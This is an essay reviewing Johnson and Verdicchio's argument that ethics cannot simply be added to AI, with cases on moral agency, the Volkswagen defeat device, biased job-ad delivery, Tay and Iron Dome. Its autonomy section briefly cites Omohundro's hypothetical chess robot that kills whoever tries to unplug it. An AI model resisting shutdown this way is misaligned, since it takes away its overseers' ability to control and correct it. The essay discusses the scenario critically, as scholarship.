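# Deborah G. Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's "Ethical AI Is Not about AI" (2023)

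## What "ethical AI" meant before 2023 and what the authors had already argued

*Ethical AI Is Not about AI* is a three-page viewpoint by the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio, published in February 2023 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that nobody can simply add ethics to a machine, embed it in one or teach it to one, because ethics, unlike code, is part of social life. They want attention to go to the people and social arrangements that the machine is part of.

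Johnson, of the University of Virginia, is a leading figure in computer ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people should use computers. Merel Noorman and Verdicchio, in their *Editors' Introduction* (2025) to a volume on her work, credit her computer ethics handbook with setting the field's agenda for generations of scholars. Verdicchio works at the University of Bergamo. By 2023 they had been writing together for several years, and "Ethical AI Is Not about AI" relies on positions they had defended at greater length elsewhere.

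### Three projects under one name

Before 2023, "ethical AI" could mean quite different projects. One was machine ethics, which tries to build machines that follow ethical principles or make ethical decisions themselves. Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*, describe its goal as an artificial moral agent, a machine that decides without human intervention. One motive is the speed of automated decisions, which, as Peterson notes in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, now makes it hard to keep a person in the loop. A programmer might write rules, such as one forbidding a hospital robot to pass on a patient's records without consent. Or a team might train a system on thousands of human judgments about right and wrong and have it apply the pattern to new cases.

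Value sensitive design, a method that dates from the 1990s, requires designers to take account of human values throughout the making of a technology. A team using it for the same hospital robot would ask early on whom the robot will affect and what those people care about, perhaps privacy, and would change the design in response. The core claim is fairly modest. It holds that explicit attention to values during design influences how the finished technology affects those values. Some writers, among them the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, went further and spoke of values embedded in the product.

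Companies and governments mostly took the easier course of publishing lists of principles. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) put the number from government agencies alone at over fifty, and one running catalogue had passed eighty entries. Deutsche Telekom and the Vatican each had a list. The same few ideals recurred: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and being able to explain what a system does.

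Munn argued that these lists are largely useless. Their terms are too vague to guide anyone, so a company can define them to suit a product it has already planned. Under a set of principles from Montreal, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet the computing behind AI adds to carbon emissions that hurt many of them. The oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. The firms that adopt these lists otherwise pay ethics little attention, as do the university courses that people take before working there. There is also no penalty for ignoring the lists. When Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles, it gave the council no power to stop a project.

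Much of Munn's argument is by example, but he also had some evidence about behaviour. McNamara and colleagues had told software engineering students and professional developers to consider the ACM's code of ethics, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. Another team interviewed people at five companies developing AI, and every participant said that ethics matters but that their development work took no account of it. Five companies is a small sample, but the experiment in particular is a good reason to think that a list of principles changes little on its own. It doesn't show what a list might do if backed by a law or an auditor, and auditing is among the remedies Munn prefers.

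Many researchers responded to such complaints by trying to turn principles into design practice. Wang and Blok (2025), in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, worry that this work can focus on individual artifacts and neglect the structural problems around them.

Moshe Vardi made a blunter complaint in *Communications of the ACM*, where he was a senior editor and where Johnson and Verdicchio's viewpoint would later appear. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, he wrote that everyone in computing promotes ethics but hardly anyone in the field will discuss how the large technology companies make their money. The ACM had begun to require people who nominate candidates for its awards to attest to the candidates' good conduct, while Google was funding the million-dollar prize for the Turing Award, the society's highest honour. Vardi considered the trade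 in personal data for targeted advertising legal, enormously profitable and unethical, and AI is the technology that makes it work. The exception he found was an ACM conference on fairness and accountability, which suspended Google's sponsorship after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their posts on the company's AI ethics team.

Vardi granted that biased algorithms are a serious issue but thought the business model was a bigger one. This shifts the ethical question from the code to the company that runs it. Johnson had been making a similar argument for years, though her reasons came from the philosophy of action and had little to do with advertising.

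### Why a computer is not a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and be held morally responsible. Johnson argued in her 2006 paper *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* that no computer is a moral agent. The paper is one of the better-known cases against machine ethics, and Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson included it in their 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*.

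Johnson begins with the conditions philosophers usually set for counting behaviour as an action. An agent must have beliefs, desires and what she calls an "intending to act", and these mental states must cause the agent's body to do something. The movement must then affect someone whom it can help or harm. She grants that computers can meet nearly all of these conditions. For example, a change inside a program can send a signal that turns off a life-support machine and harms the patient. But the computer lacks the mental states, above all the intending to act.

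In Johnson's example, John and Jack have the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something reprehensible, and each sees a gun within reach. John picks it up and fires, but Jack does not. Since their beliefs and desires match, the difference must be that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks that morality makes no sense without it.

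A defender of machine ethics can reply that some computers are not deterministic either. Neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers cannot follow, so perhaps they too are free. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a machine's indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the respect that matters for morality. That seems right, but she goes on to conclude that computers can never be independent moral agents. Our ignorance supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet given a good reason to treat them as such.

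Johnson also rejects the view that computers are neutral tools, and she criticises people who leave them out of morality altogether. Suppose soldiers lay a landmine, and years after the war a child steps on it and dies. Nobody meant to kill this child, and no person did anything at the moment of the explosion. But the mine differs from a falling rock because a designer made it to go off under any sufficient weight, soldiers chose the field, and it has stayed ready to explode ever since. Johnson calls this readiness the mine's intentionality. She means that people have set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, not that it has a mind. Computers have intentionality in the same sense, which is why she calls them moral entities.

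Johnson argues that the designer and user of an artifact remain part of what it does even when it can learn. Her example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and improves its methods as it goes. After a while, neither its designer nor its user may know exactly how it works. For Johnson, this shows only that both took a risk with something they did not fully understand. She thinks it is dangerous to call such a program an agent in its own right, because doing so separates its behaviour from the people who made and released it, and encourages the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own that nobody can alter.

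### Autonomy and the people around the machine

Johnson and Verdicchio applied this idea to the public debate about AI in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). They criticized writers who predicted that autonomous machines would escape human control, and traced the alarm to two faults in how people talk about AI. The word "autonomy" leads the public to credit machines with something like human freedom, and the humans who build and run the machines are left out of the discussion. Their remedy starts by distinguishing computational artifacts from AI systems.

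A computational artifact is a thing that works by computation, such as a program, a computer or a robot, considered apart from the people around it. A sociotechnical system consists of computational artifacts together with the people, organisations, rules and shared meanings that make them work and produce their effects. Johnson and Verdicchio reserve the term "AI system" for the sociotechnical system. A new digital currency shows why they distinguish the two. Its program can run perfectly, but there is no new money until a network of people accepts certain computer states as having value. Similarly, a drone strike counts as an act of war because governments treat it as one.

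They then explain autonomy as the extent to which an artifact's course of action takes shape at run time, from conditions in the environment and without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no human help, but nobody would call it autonomous, because the programmer has settled every step in advance. Suppose instead that a program buys shares in the best available company, according to criteria in its code, and two companies tie. One version of the program stops and asks its owner which to buy. Another picks the older company or chooses at random. What either version does depends on market data that arrive while it is running, but only the second can finish without its owner. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees and has nothing to do with free will.

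This also explains why autonomous artifacts can surprise us. Their owners have stopped watching and so do not know what input the artifacts have received. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the surprise has limits. A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may turn up anywhere on the floor, but it will not climb the wall, because it has no parts for climbing. They use the same reasoning against Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had imagined a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it. The robot could do this only if somebody had given it sensors and limbs suited to killing, and instructions to move them.

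This argument is excellent for vacuum cleaners but much weaker for a program that can write and run code on a networked computer, because such a program can do almost anything a person can do from a keyboard. Johnson and Verdicchio also allow that the instruction to pull a trigger might reach the robot's memory indirectly, through machine learning. That is a large concession, since it means the instruction can be there without anyone having written it or known about it. The limits are still real in such cases, but they may be too wide to reassure anybody.

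Their other complaint, which does not depend on those limits, is about what they call sociotechnical blindness, or overlooking the people and institutions that are part of any AI system. Writers who describe today's software turning into tomorrow's killer robot tend to skip the steps where people fund the research, choose the hardware, decide where to use the result and arrange for others to monitor it. Without those steps, the machine seems to have arrived by itself and there seems to be nobody to question about it.

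Johnson and Verdicchio think that this kind of blindness lies behind the "responsibility gap", a notion the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias holds that the less people can control complex computer technologies, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for what the technologies do. He imagined a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, gallops round the apartment and injures a child. He thought nobody was at fault because nobody could have foreseen this. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power, and legs that can gallop, should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. This reply works for the dog, because a competent engineer could have foreseen the accident, but it works less well for harms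 that no competent engineer would have foreseen. For those, Johnson and Verdicchio must rely on the claim that releasing a machine capable of harming people is itself a human act, and that humans are responsible for the consequences.

### Who acts when software cheats

A real case let them say more about how people and artifacts share in an action. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test it switched the pollution controls on. In ordinary driving it switched them off, and emissions rose to as much as forty times the legal limit. Johnson and Verdicchio, in *AI, agency and responsibility* (2018), ask who or what acted here. (The paper went online in January 2018 and belongs to the 2019 volume of the journal *AI & Society*.)

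Johnson and Verdicchio begin with two familiar senses of agency. Causal agency is the power to bring something about, which the defeat device had. Intentional agency is the capacity to act on intentions, which they attribute only to the managers and engineers. Neither sense captures the whole fraud, because the people needed the software to cheat the test and the software existed only because they had it made. So Johnson and Verdicchio propose a "triadic agency" that joins a user, a designer and an artifact. The user is whoever commissions the artifact to reach a goal, which in this case means top management, not the driver. Management wanted a car that would pass the test and still perform well. The engineers designed a way to achieve this, and the device carried it out.

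Johnson and Verdicchio separate agency from responsibility, so the software shares agency with the managers and engineers but bears no responsibility. How much blame the managers and engineers each deserve depends on what they intended. Managers claimed that the engineers had installed the device on their own initiative, but the managers had set the goals and built a company in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

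Johnson and Verdicchio next replace the engineers with an advanced AI that writes the cheating code after management has asked only for a car that passes the test cheaply. In their view, the AI still has only causal agency, so they turn to the people who commissioned and built it. They ask whether management requested a system that would solve problems regardless of the law, and whether its makers neglected to find out if it would work under legal constraints. However long the chain becomes, they expect to find human decisions somewhere along it, though they admit that a longer chain makes responsibility harder to assign.

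Johnson and Verdicchio's reason for holding only humans responsible differs slightly from the one Johnson gave in 2006. They write that responsibility is a mechanism for motivating people to behave in certain ways, so it should fall on those who can make bad outcomes less likely. One can accept this without any view about freedom. But it would not by itself exclude a machine that changed its conduct in response to blame, so they still need the claim that such a machine has no intentions.

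Johnson and Verdicchio are firm that AI does not have intentions now, but more careful than Johnson had been about whether it ever could. "AI is computational, whereas intentions are not," they write, and they call the two ontologically different, meaning that they are different kinds of thing. But they concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that a computation could be the same thing as a human mental state. Noorman and Verdicchio are just as careful in 2025, when they describe humans as the only full-fledged moral agents "for now". "Ethical AI Is Not about AI" relies on a similar distinction, this time between AI and ethics.

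## The 2023 argument that ethics cannot simply be added to AI

*Ethical AI Is Not about AI* criticizes proposals to inject ethical principles into AI, add an ethical dimension to machines or teach machines to act ethically. Johnson and Verdicchio summarize these proposals in the subtitle as the equation "Ethics + AI = Ethical AI", which they call questionable.

The proposals come from people with quite different aims, and Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) list several in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*. Ronald Arkin wanted to codify ethical behaviour inside machines, including robots that use lethal force. Amitai and Oren Etzioni wrote in *Communications of the ACM* in 2016 about designing AI that obeys laws and values. Others write about integrating values into technical design, embedding them in AI or aligning AI with them. Johnson and Verdicchio think all this language suggests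 additivity, the assumption that ethics and AI are two ingredients that people can combine to get ethical AI.

The list is a little too inclusive. Someone who embeds a value in a program does claim to put something in it, but others on the list may only be making claims about how a machine should behave, not what it contains. A driver can obey the speed limit without containing it, and a carpenter can align a shelf with a window without adding anything to the shelf.

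### The argument in steps

According to a library abstract of the viewpoint, Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a requirement of ontological likeness, meaning that ethics and AI must be the same kind of thing. They also ask whether ethics is a form of computation and whether social conventions and practices could link it to AI. The reasoning that connects these topics is in Johnson and Verdicchio's 2024 paper, which they had submitted by October 2022, four months before the viewpoint appeared. There they write about values where the viewpoint has ethics. With the paper's help, one can reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

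1. People can add one thing to another only if the two are the same kind of thing.
2. AI, taken as computational artifacts, is computational.
3. Ethics is social and not computational.
4. So nobody can add ethics to AI taken as computational artifacts.
5. AI, taken as a sociotechnical system, includes people with their conventions and practices.
6. So ethics and sociotechnical systems are both social, and it makes sense to ask how they are related.

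The argument depends mainly on Premise 1, which Johnson and Verdicchio do not defend in 2024. They observe that values and computational artifacts are ontologically distinct and immediately conclude that nobody can add them together. Instead of defending this step, they ask how an abstract, social concept could be "in" a concrete, computational thing, and how a series of 0s and 1s could immutably carry a human notion. These are good questions, but somebody might be able to answer them.

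Step 6 shows only that it is sensible to ask how AI and ethics influence each other. Johnson and Verdicchio do not think that people can embed values in a sociotechnical system either, so on their view one thing must be like another to be added to it, but likeness is not enough.

### Whether adding requires likeness

Premise 1 is plausible if taken literally. Three metres can be added to two metres, but not to two kilograms. But engineers who speak of adding ethics to a machine mean something closer to what the designer of a calculator does with arithmetic.

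Numbers are abstract and circuits are physical, so a calculator is as different from a number as it is from a moral principle. It can still represent arithmetic, because its designer chooses a code in which patterns of voltage stand for numbers, then wires the circuit so that the patterns for 2 and 3 produce the pattern for 5. This raises the question of why a machine couldn't represent ethics too.

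Johnson and Verdicchio discuss a program that records men as 0 and women as 1. In their view, the digit represents gender only because people agree on what it stands for. That agreement can break down, for instance when some programmers want further values for non-binary users. One could say the same of a calculator, whose display shows the number seven only to people who know how to read it.

That is true, but the same reasoning would imply that nobody can add arithmetic to a machine, and nobody worries about that. Income tax is a closer comparison, because tax law is thoroughly social. Legislators write it, courts interpret it, and it changes almost every year. Yet tax software usually calculates what people owe correctly. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly point out that the software stays correct only because people revise it whenever the law changes, and that its results matter only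 because a tax authority accepts them. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody can put tax rules into a program.

A better reply is that ethics is harder to pin down than arithmetic or tax law. Johnson and Verdicchio describe social values as fluid. They note that respect for persons had no connection to medicine until the 1970s, when people began to interpret it as requiring doctors to get informed consent before experimenting on patients. A program written in 1960 to respect persons would have had no rule about this, and no legislature would have told the programmer exactly when to add one. This is a real difficulty in representing something that changes and that people dispute, but it would remain even if ethics and computation were the same kind of thing, so it doesn't support premise 1.

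Johnson and Verdicchio also argue from bias, holding that code alone cannot represent it because people can observe bias only once a program has run and those it affects have interpreted the results. But bias can exist before anyone observes it. Suppose a hiring program contains an instruction to reject every applicant whose record has a 1 in a certain field, and the firm's documentation explains that 1 means female. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the digits mean nothing without the people who use them, so an auditor would need the documentation as well as the code. But an auditor who has read both can tell that the program will discriminate against women before it processes any applications.

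Johnson's landmine example suggests the same thing, because the mine was ready to explode for years before anyone stepped on it. A hiring program could presumably be ready to discriminate in the same sense.

In 2024 Johnson and Verdicchio partly accept this. They warn against choosing between values in the artifact and values in people's perceptions, because an artifact's characteristics lead people to attribute values to it. If so, a programmer who changes those characteristics can change which values people have reason to attribute, which is close to what many engineers mean by adding ethics to a machine.

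### Whether ethics is computational

Some ethical rules seem computational. A hospital robot, for example, can use an ordinary conditional instruction to check whether a patient has signed a consent form before it passes on a record. Most rules are harder to apply. Under a rule against violence, it is unclear whether yelling at someone counts as violent, or restraining someone who is about to step into traffic. The answer depends on the situation and on which other rules apply to it, so anyone who uses the rule has to deliberate. A supporter of computational ethics can accept all this and treat the deliberation as a computation that takes in the situation, finds the other relevant rules and works out what they jointly require.

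Behaviour that a rule merely governs differs from behaviour that follows a rule. A thermostat switches the heating on below a certain temperature without considering whether the rule applies that day, whereas a nurse deciding whether it would be violent to restrain a patient does consider this. A computational account of ethics has to cover both, and the nurse is the harder case. Building a machine like her is also more worrying, since a machine that interprets its rules may interpret them differently from the people who wrote them.

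Johnson and Verdicchio cannot rule out such an account, since they conceded in 2018 that they had no decisive evidence against computationalism. If a human mental state could be a computation, so could the nurse's deliberation. At least part of ethics would then be the same kind of thing as a program, and Premise 3 would need some qualification.

Their best answer is that ethics takes place among people, not inside one head. Even if each person's thinking were a computation, consent would still involve at least two people, and blame would still depend on a community that accepts some excuses and rejects others. Similarly, the program for the digital currency in their 2017 paper could run perfectly without any new money existing. This answer is strong against the view that a program could contain the whole of ethics, but much less effective against someone who wants a machine to reason about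 right and wrong as well as one nurse does and doesn't expect it to replace the community.

The proposal to teach machines ethics raises the same issue. When parents teach a child to keep promises, the child learns to make promises, to resent people who break them and to apologise after breaking one. A program trained on thousands of human judgments learns a pattern in them. Johnson and Verdicchio could grant this and still deny that the program takes part in the practice, which would fit their view that only people bear responsibility. But a program that could reliably predict which acts people condemn would still help a designer who wanted a machine to avoid those acts, even if the program were not considered a participant in ethics.

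The other half of premise 3, that ethics is social, is not obvious either. Many philosophers think some moral claims would be true even if every society rejected them. They would say slavery was wrong even in places where everyone who had a say approved of it. On this view, ethics is more like arithmetic than money, and step 6 fails because a sociotechnical system, like a program, would be a different kind of thing from ethics.

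Johnson and Verdicchio avoid this problem in 2024 by writing about values, which they define as what a person or group regards as having importance or worth. Values in this sense depend on people. But people who want ethical AI usually want more than AI that reflects what some group regards as important, since groups have regarded many terrible things as important.

### What else "ethical AI" might mean

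The phrase "ethical AI" can also be used without implying that ethics is added to AI. A salad is called healthy because it is good for the people who eat it, and nobody objects that lettuce and health are different kinds of thing. Perhaps an ethical AI is likewise just one that behaves as human standards require. If so, the equation in the paper's subtitle would misdescribe what people who call for ethical AI want, and a fault in the equation would not count against them.

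Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that people set the standards and judge whether the machine meets them. They could also point out that the same behaviour may meet a standard in one setting and fail it in another. Suppose the hospital robot never passes on a record without a signed form, and the hospital then starts making every patient sign a blanket form at the front desk. The patients would lose most of their privacy, even though the robot would behave exactly as before and an engineer who looked only at its code would find nothing wrong.

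This is the best argument for the viewpoint's title, but it does not require premise 1. One could also accept it and still call the robot ethical in one hospital and unethical in another.

Johnson and Verdicchio note in 2024 that computer scientists often agree to call a particular line of code an instance of a value, and say that if this helps a team to work better, "so be it". They object only when people outside the team speak this way, especially in public debate, because it misleads. They could insist that the engineers are using a figure of speech, as sailors do when they call a ship "she", and that values remain in people. This would preserve their ontological claim, but it would not require engineers to do anything differently. The argument would then amount to advice about how to talk to the public, which is sensible but much less ambitious than the claim that the equation makes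 no sense.

### Which projects the argument affects

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) distinguishes ethics and AI, ethics in AI, and ethics of AI. Even in their ordinary senses, these labels help identify whom Johnson and Verdicchio argue against.

Johnson and Verdicchio reject ethics in AI if it means putting principles inside a machine. Machine ethics is the clearest example. Value sensitive design is a mixed case, because their complaint is about the leap some scholars make from a design process that takes account of values to a product that has values in it. A team could use the method on the hospital robot without claiming that the finished robot contains anything but parts and code.

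If ethics of AI means asking what people should build, buy and permit, then it doesn't matter whether ethics can be added to AI, and Johnson and Verdicchio are doing ethics of AI themselves. Many of the lists of principles that companies and governments publish are also ethics of AI in this sense, at least where they tell organisations how to behave. Munn's complaint that nobody enforces these lists is a serious problem for them, but it is unrelated to the difference between ethics and code. The label "ethics and AI" is broad enough to cover work of either sort.

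Ratti also reports two common complaints about AI ethics as a field, that it gives practitioners too little guidance on how to bring ethics into their daily work, and that practitioners who do have tools for this tend to adopt them uncritically. Johnson and Verdicchio help to explain the uncritical use of tools, because anyone who thinks of ethics as an ingredient will expect to find it ready made. But their own work is open to the complaint about guidance.

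### What they would have people do instead

At the end of the 2024 paper, Johnson and Verdicchio say slightly more about what attention to people and social arrangements would involve. They accept that redesign can solve some of the problems with AI, but they expect redesign to involve much more than re-coding and do not want society to leave it to engineers and computer scientists alone.

Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this with the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. The proposal would ban systems that pose an "unacceptable risk", such as voice-activated toys that encourage "dangerous behaviour" in children. They point out that what counts as unacceptable or dangerous is open to debate and varies with culture and context. A toymaker therefore cannot determine whether a toy is acceptable by inspecting its code.

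Johnson and Verdicchio do not specify who should join the engineers, or what power these people should have over a product that a company wants to sell. They also do not explain how a regulator should decide what "dangerous" means while people still disagree about it, although anyone enforcing a ban on dangerous toys has to decide. The team building the hospital robot must still choose whether it will check for consent and what it will do when a patient is unconscious. The advice to look at the social arrangements around the robot is good, but the team will need much more guidance to make these choices.

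*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same recommendation in more definite terms. It argues that the people and organisations around the artifact need to be ethical, trustworthy and responsible, rather than the artifact itself, and that guidelines and principles should address the whole sociotechnical setting in which they develop and use AI. On its account, they are accountable both for what their applications do and for deciding to use AI in a given context. The second kind of accountability is especially useful because it concerns a specific decision. A hospital that bought the robot cannot answer a patient's complaint by defending the robot's code, since the patient may want to know why the hospital bought a robot at all.

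*Relational Artificial Intelligence* supports this recommendation without any premise about ontological likeness. It needs only the premises that nobody can consider the technology's effects apart from its social setting and that people can take responsibility for those effects. Johnson and Verdicchio could defend their own recommendation in the same way. They had already made most of that argument in their paper on the Volkswagen fraud, without relying on any claim about whether ethics can be added to a program.

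## How the authors extended the argument to values in 2024

In their longer paper, which *AI & Society* accepted in December 2023 and published in 2024, Johnson and Verdicchio test their position on three cases: a system that distributes job advertisements, a chatbot and an anti-missile system. The cases matter because the general claim that values and code are different kinds of thing settles little by itself.

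### Values and co-production

Johnson and Verdicchio take their definition of a value from psychology. They focus mainly on social values, which people learn from their family, culture or country and often interpret differently. For example, some companies think they respect privacy if their customers have agreed to a complicated policy, often by default and without reading it. Activists call this a sham. Both sides say they value privacy, so a programmer who wanted to embed it would first have to decide whose interpretation to use.

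Instead of embedding, they propose co-production, the thesis that technology and society, including its values, shape each other. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, developed the idea to counter the habit of treating technology and values as separate. Privacy again seems a good illustration, since concern about it led companies to write policies, and the ease of clicking "I agree" may then have helped turn consent into a formality.

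Co-production is hard to object to when stated this generally, but people who talk of embedding values can accept it too. Suppose an engineer builds one interpretation of privacy into a program, and ten years later most people interpret privacy differently, partly because of programs like this one. The engineer still built in the old interpretation. So Johnson and Verdicchio need the cases to show that embedding is the wrong idea, and not just an incomplete one.

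### Why fewer women saw a job advertisement

The advertising case comes from the marketing scholars Lambrecht and Tucker (2019). *Algorithmic Bias?* describes a Facebook campaign in 191 countries for a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad's text was "Information about STEM careers", and the website asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. The website offered to pay at most 20 cents per click, and later raised that limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries.

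Facebook showed the ad to men about 2.53 million times and to women about 1.98 million times, a difference of roughly 28 per cent. The gap was 15 per cent among people under 25 and 45 per cent among those aged 35 to 44.

Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, at 0.167 per cent against 0.131 per cent, which counts against the idea that Facebook's algorithm had learned that women ignore such ads. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and in most of the figures that Lambrecht and Tucker collected they were more active than men. To check whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice, Lambrecht and Tucker compared the gap in who saw the ad with World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country, and found no clear relationship. This check was fairly crude, since they had the equality index for only 42 countries and treated the others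 as if they scored low.

Their preferred explanation is that ads cost more to show to women. The bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers were on average about 5 cents higher for women than for men, and the difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. Data from a separate online retailer showed that women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, which suggests that shops have good reason to pay more to reach women.

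When someone opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Roughly, it multiplies each bid by a quality score, which predicts how likely the person is to click, and shows the ad with the highest result. The invented numbers below illustrate how this can disadvantage women.

| Person opening the page | Ad | Bid per click | Quality score | Bid × quality score |
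|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | STEM careers | 20 cents | 5 | 100 |
| Man | Retailer | 15 cents | 5 | 75 |
| Woman | STEM careers | 20 cents | 6 | 120 |
| Woman | Retailer | 30 cents | 5 | 150 |

The careers ad wins the auction for the man but loses the auction for the woman, although the careers website bid the same for both and the woman is more likely to click. If the retailer takes part in only four auctions out of ten, the careers ad will reach every man but only six women in ten. The careers website would have to bid more than 25 cents to beat the retailer for the woman. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) finds the same effect in simulations that use American employment data. When women cost more to reach, an employer who bids the same for everyone will reach disproportionately many men, especially on a small budget.

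Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that "gender and gender bias were not in the code". The outcome depended on a rule for ranking ads, but also on what retailers would pay and on social ideas about who does the shopping. Lambrecht and Tucker similarly argue that a regulator who read the algorithm would probably have found only an attempt to keep advertising cheap, and would not have foreseen the result without knowing the market. This is good evidence that people cannot always find discrimination by inspecting a program.

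Johnson and Verdicchio treat the price explanation as settled, but Lambrecht and Tucker, who could see neither Facebook's algorithm nor the rival bids, call their evidence for it "suggestive rather than conclusive". A later audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), gives some reason for caution. It compared ads for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart in North Carolina. The two jobs have similar requirements, but the companies' existing drivers differ in their mix of men and women. Although the ads used gender-neutral words and pictures, the auditors found a significant gender skew in how Facebook delivered them and none on LinkedIn.

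Other advertisers' bids to reach women should affect two such similar ads about equally. So if Facebook showed the ads to different mixes of men and women, the more likely cause is its own prediction of who would respond to each. That would be much closer to bias in the artifact. The platform must have learned the pattern from people, as Johnson and Verdicchio could reply, but the pattern would now be stored in the platform's software, where an engineer could look for it.

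### The chatbot that learned from trolls

Microsoft released Tay in 2016 as a Twitter account that would talk to people and pick up their habits of speech. Internet trolls coordinated to feed it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was publishing racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets.

Marty Wolf and colleagues argued afterwards that developers of software that learns from the public have extra responsibilities, because they must consider everything the software might learn. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that this overlooks the trolls. They are willing to call Tay racist, but only if "Tay" means a sociotechnical system that includes the people it learned from. They argue that Microsoft's programmers could not remove racism from everything Tay might write just by changing the code. The programmers would also need up-to-date knowledge of a society's attitudes and control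 over who talked to Tay, and they would have to resort to surveillance and censorship.

The trolls belong in the explanation, but the program changed over time. Tay's code presumably contained nothing racist on the morning of its release. By the time Microsoft shut it down, it had stored what the trolls taught it, and it might well have gone on producing racist tweets even if every troll had logged off. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that racism was not embedded in the algorithm is therefore plausible for the program as Microsoft wrote it, but much less so for the program at shutdown. The thought experiment also sets a very high standard. Re-coding could not have prevented every racist tweet, but blocking the crudest slurs would have prevented some.

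Johnson and Verdicchio also use Tay to illustrate co-production. They say that racism in society shaped Tay, and that Tay in turn gave the word "racism" a new meaning, because racism could now take the form of an AI. But the meaning probably did not change. People called laws and school tests racist long before there were chatbots, and calling a chatbot racist seems to apply the old meaning to a new thing.

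### What happened to the value in the Iron Dome

The Iron Dome is an Israeli system that detects incoming missiles and intercepts those heading for something valuable. It can fail if too many missiles arrive at once or if their flight is too short, and militants have used both tactics to find its limits. Israelis may associate it with defending Israeli lives, while others see it as a tool of hegemony or an obstacle to peace. Johnson and Verdicchio take this as evidence that the values people attribute to the system depend on their relation to it.

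They then imagine that the Iron Dome stops every attack for a while. Anyone who believes in embedded values would say that its designers had successfully embedded the defence of Israeli lives. Hamas then finds a tactic that gets through, and Israelis die, though no programmer has changed the code. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has been "disembedded", whether the opposite value of harming Israeli lives has replaced it, and whether Hamas did the embedding. They think these questions are absurd, and that the absurdity counts against the idea of embedding.

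They argue against Ibo van de Poel's 2020 account of embedded values in AI. On his account, an artifact embodies a value if it can contribute to that value, under appropriate circumstances, because somebody designed it to. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to hold back floods and it can do so. A bread knife does not embody killing, since nobody designed it for that, and a pacemaker too badly made to work does not embody well-being. Van de Poel distinguishes embodied values from realised values, which come about when people use the artifact.

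This lets van de Poel easily account for a few missiles getting through. The Iron Dome still embodies the defence of Israeli lives but has failed to realise it this time. Similarly, he says that one fatal accident may not be enough to call a self-driving car unsafe. Harming Israelis has not become an embodied value, because nobody designed the system to harm them.

If the new tactic instead works every time, Van de Poel could say that the circumstances are no longer appropriate, but this would be a strange excuse for an anti-missile system, whose designers should expect the enemy to adapt. He would do better to admit that the system no longer embodies the value, even though its code hasn't changed. A vaccine can likewise stop being effective when a virus mutates, without any change in the vial, and nobody infers that its effectiveness was only ever in people's minds. Johnson and Verdicchio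 have shown that whether an artifact serves a value depends partly on the world around it, but not that the value is merely something people attribute to it.

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, warn that machine learning may lead AI systems to adapt in ways that "disembody" the values embedded in them, so that those values are lost. They are describing a system that changes itself, but in the Iron Dome case the enemy changes. Van de Poel would need to extend the idea to cover both cases.

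### Whether they read van de Poel fairly

Johnson and Verdicchio complain that it is hard to tell whether van de Poel thinks values are in the code. In their view, he seems to believe that designers put values into an AI by repeatedly changing its code, and his model of the Iron Dome would include only the designers.

This reading of the 2020 account is unfair. Van de Poel says outright that AI systems are sociotechnical systems, whose parts include people and institutions as well as ordinary artifacts, artificial agents and the technical norms that regulate those agents. By institutions he means social rules, such as the rule that drivers in the Netherlands keep to the right. When a system does not realise the value its designers intended, one of his remedies is to change how people use it rather than its design. He suggests that institutions will often be the best thing to redesign, and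 warns that it may be misleading to concentrate on building values into artificial agents while ignoring the rest of the system.

Van de Poel and Olya Kudina have since moved even closer to Johnson and Verdicchio's position. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (2024), they discuss an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether its use is fair depends partly on the algorithm itself, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal. They also describe the relation between values and technology as co-productive.

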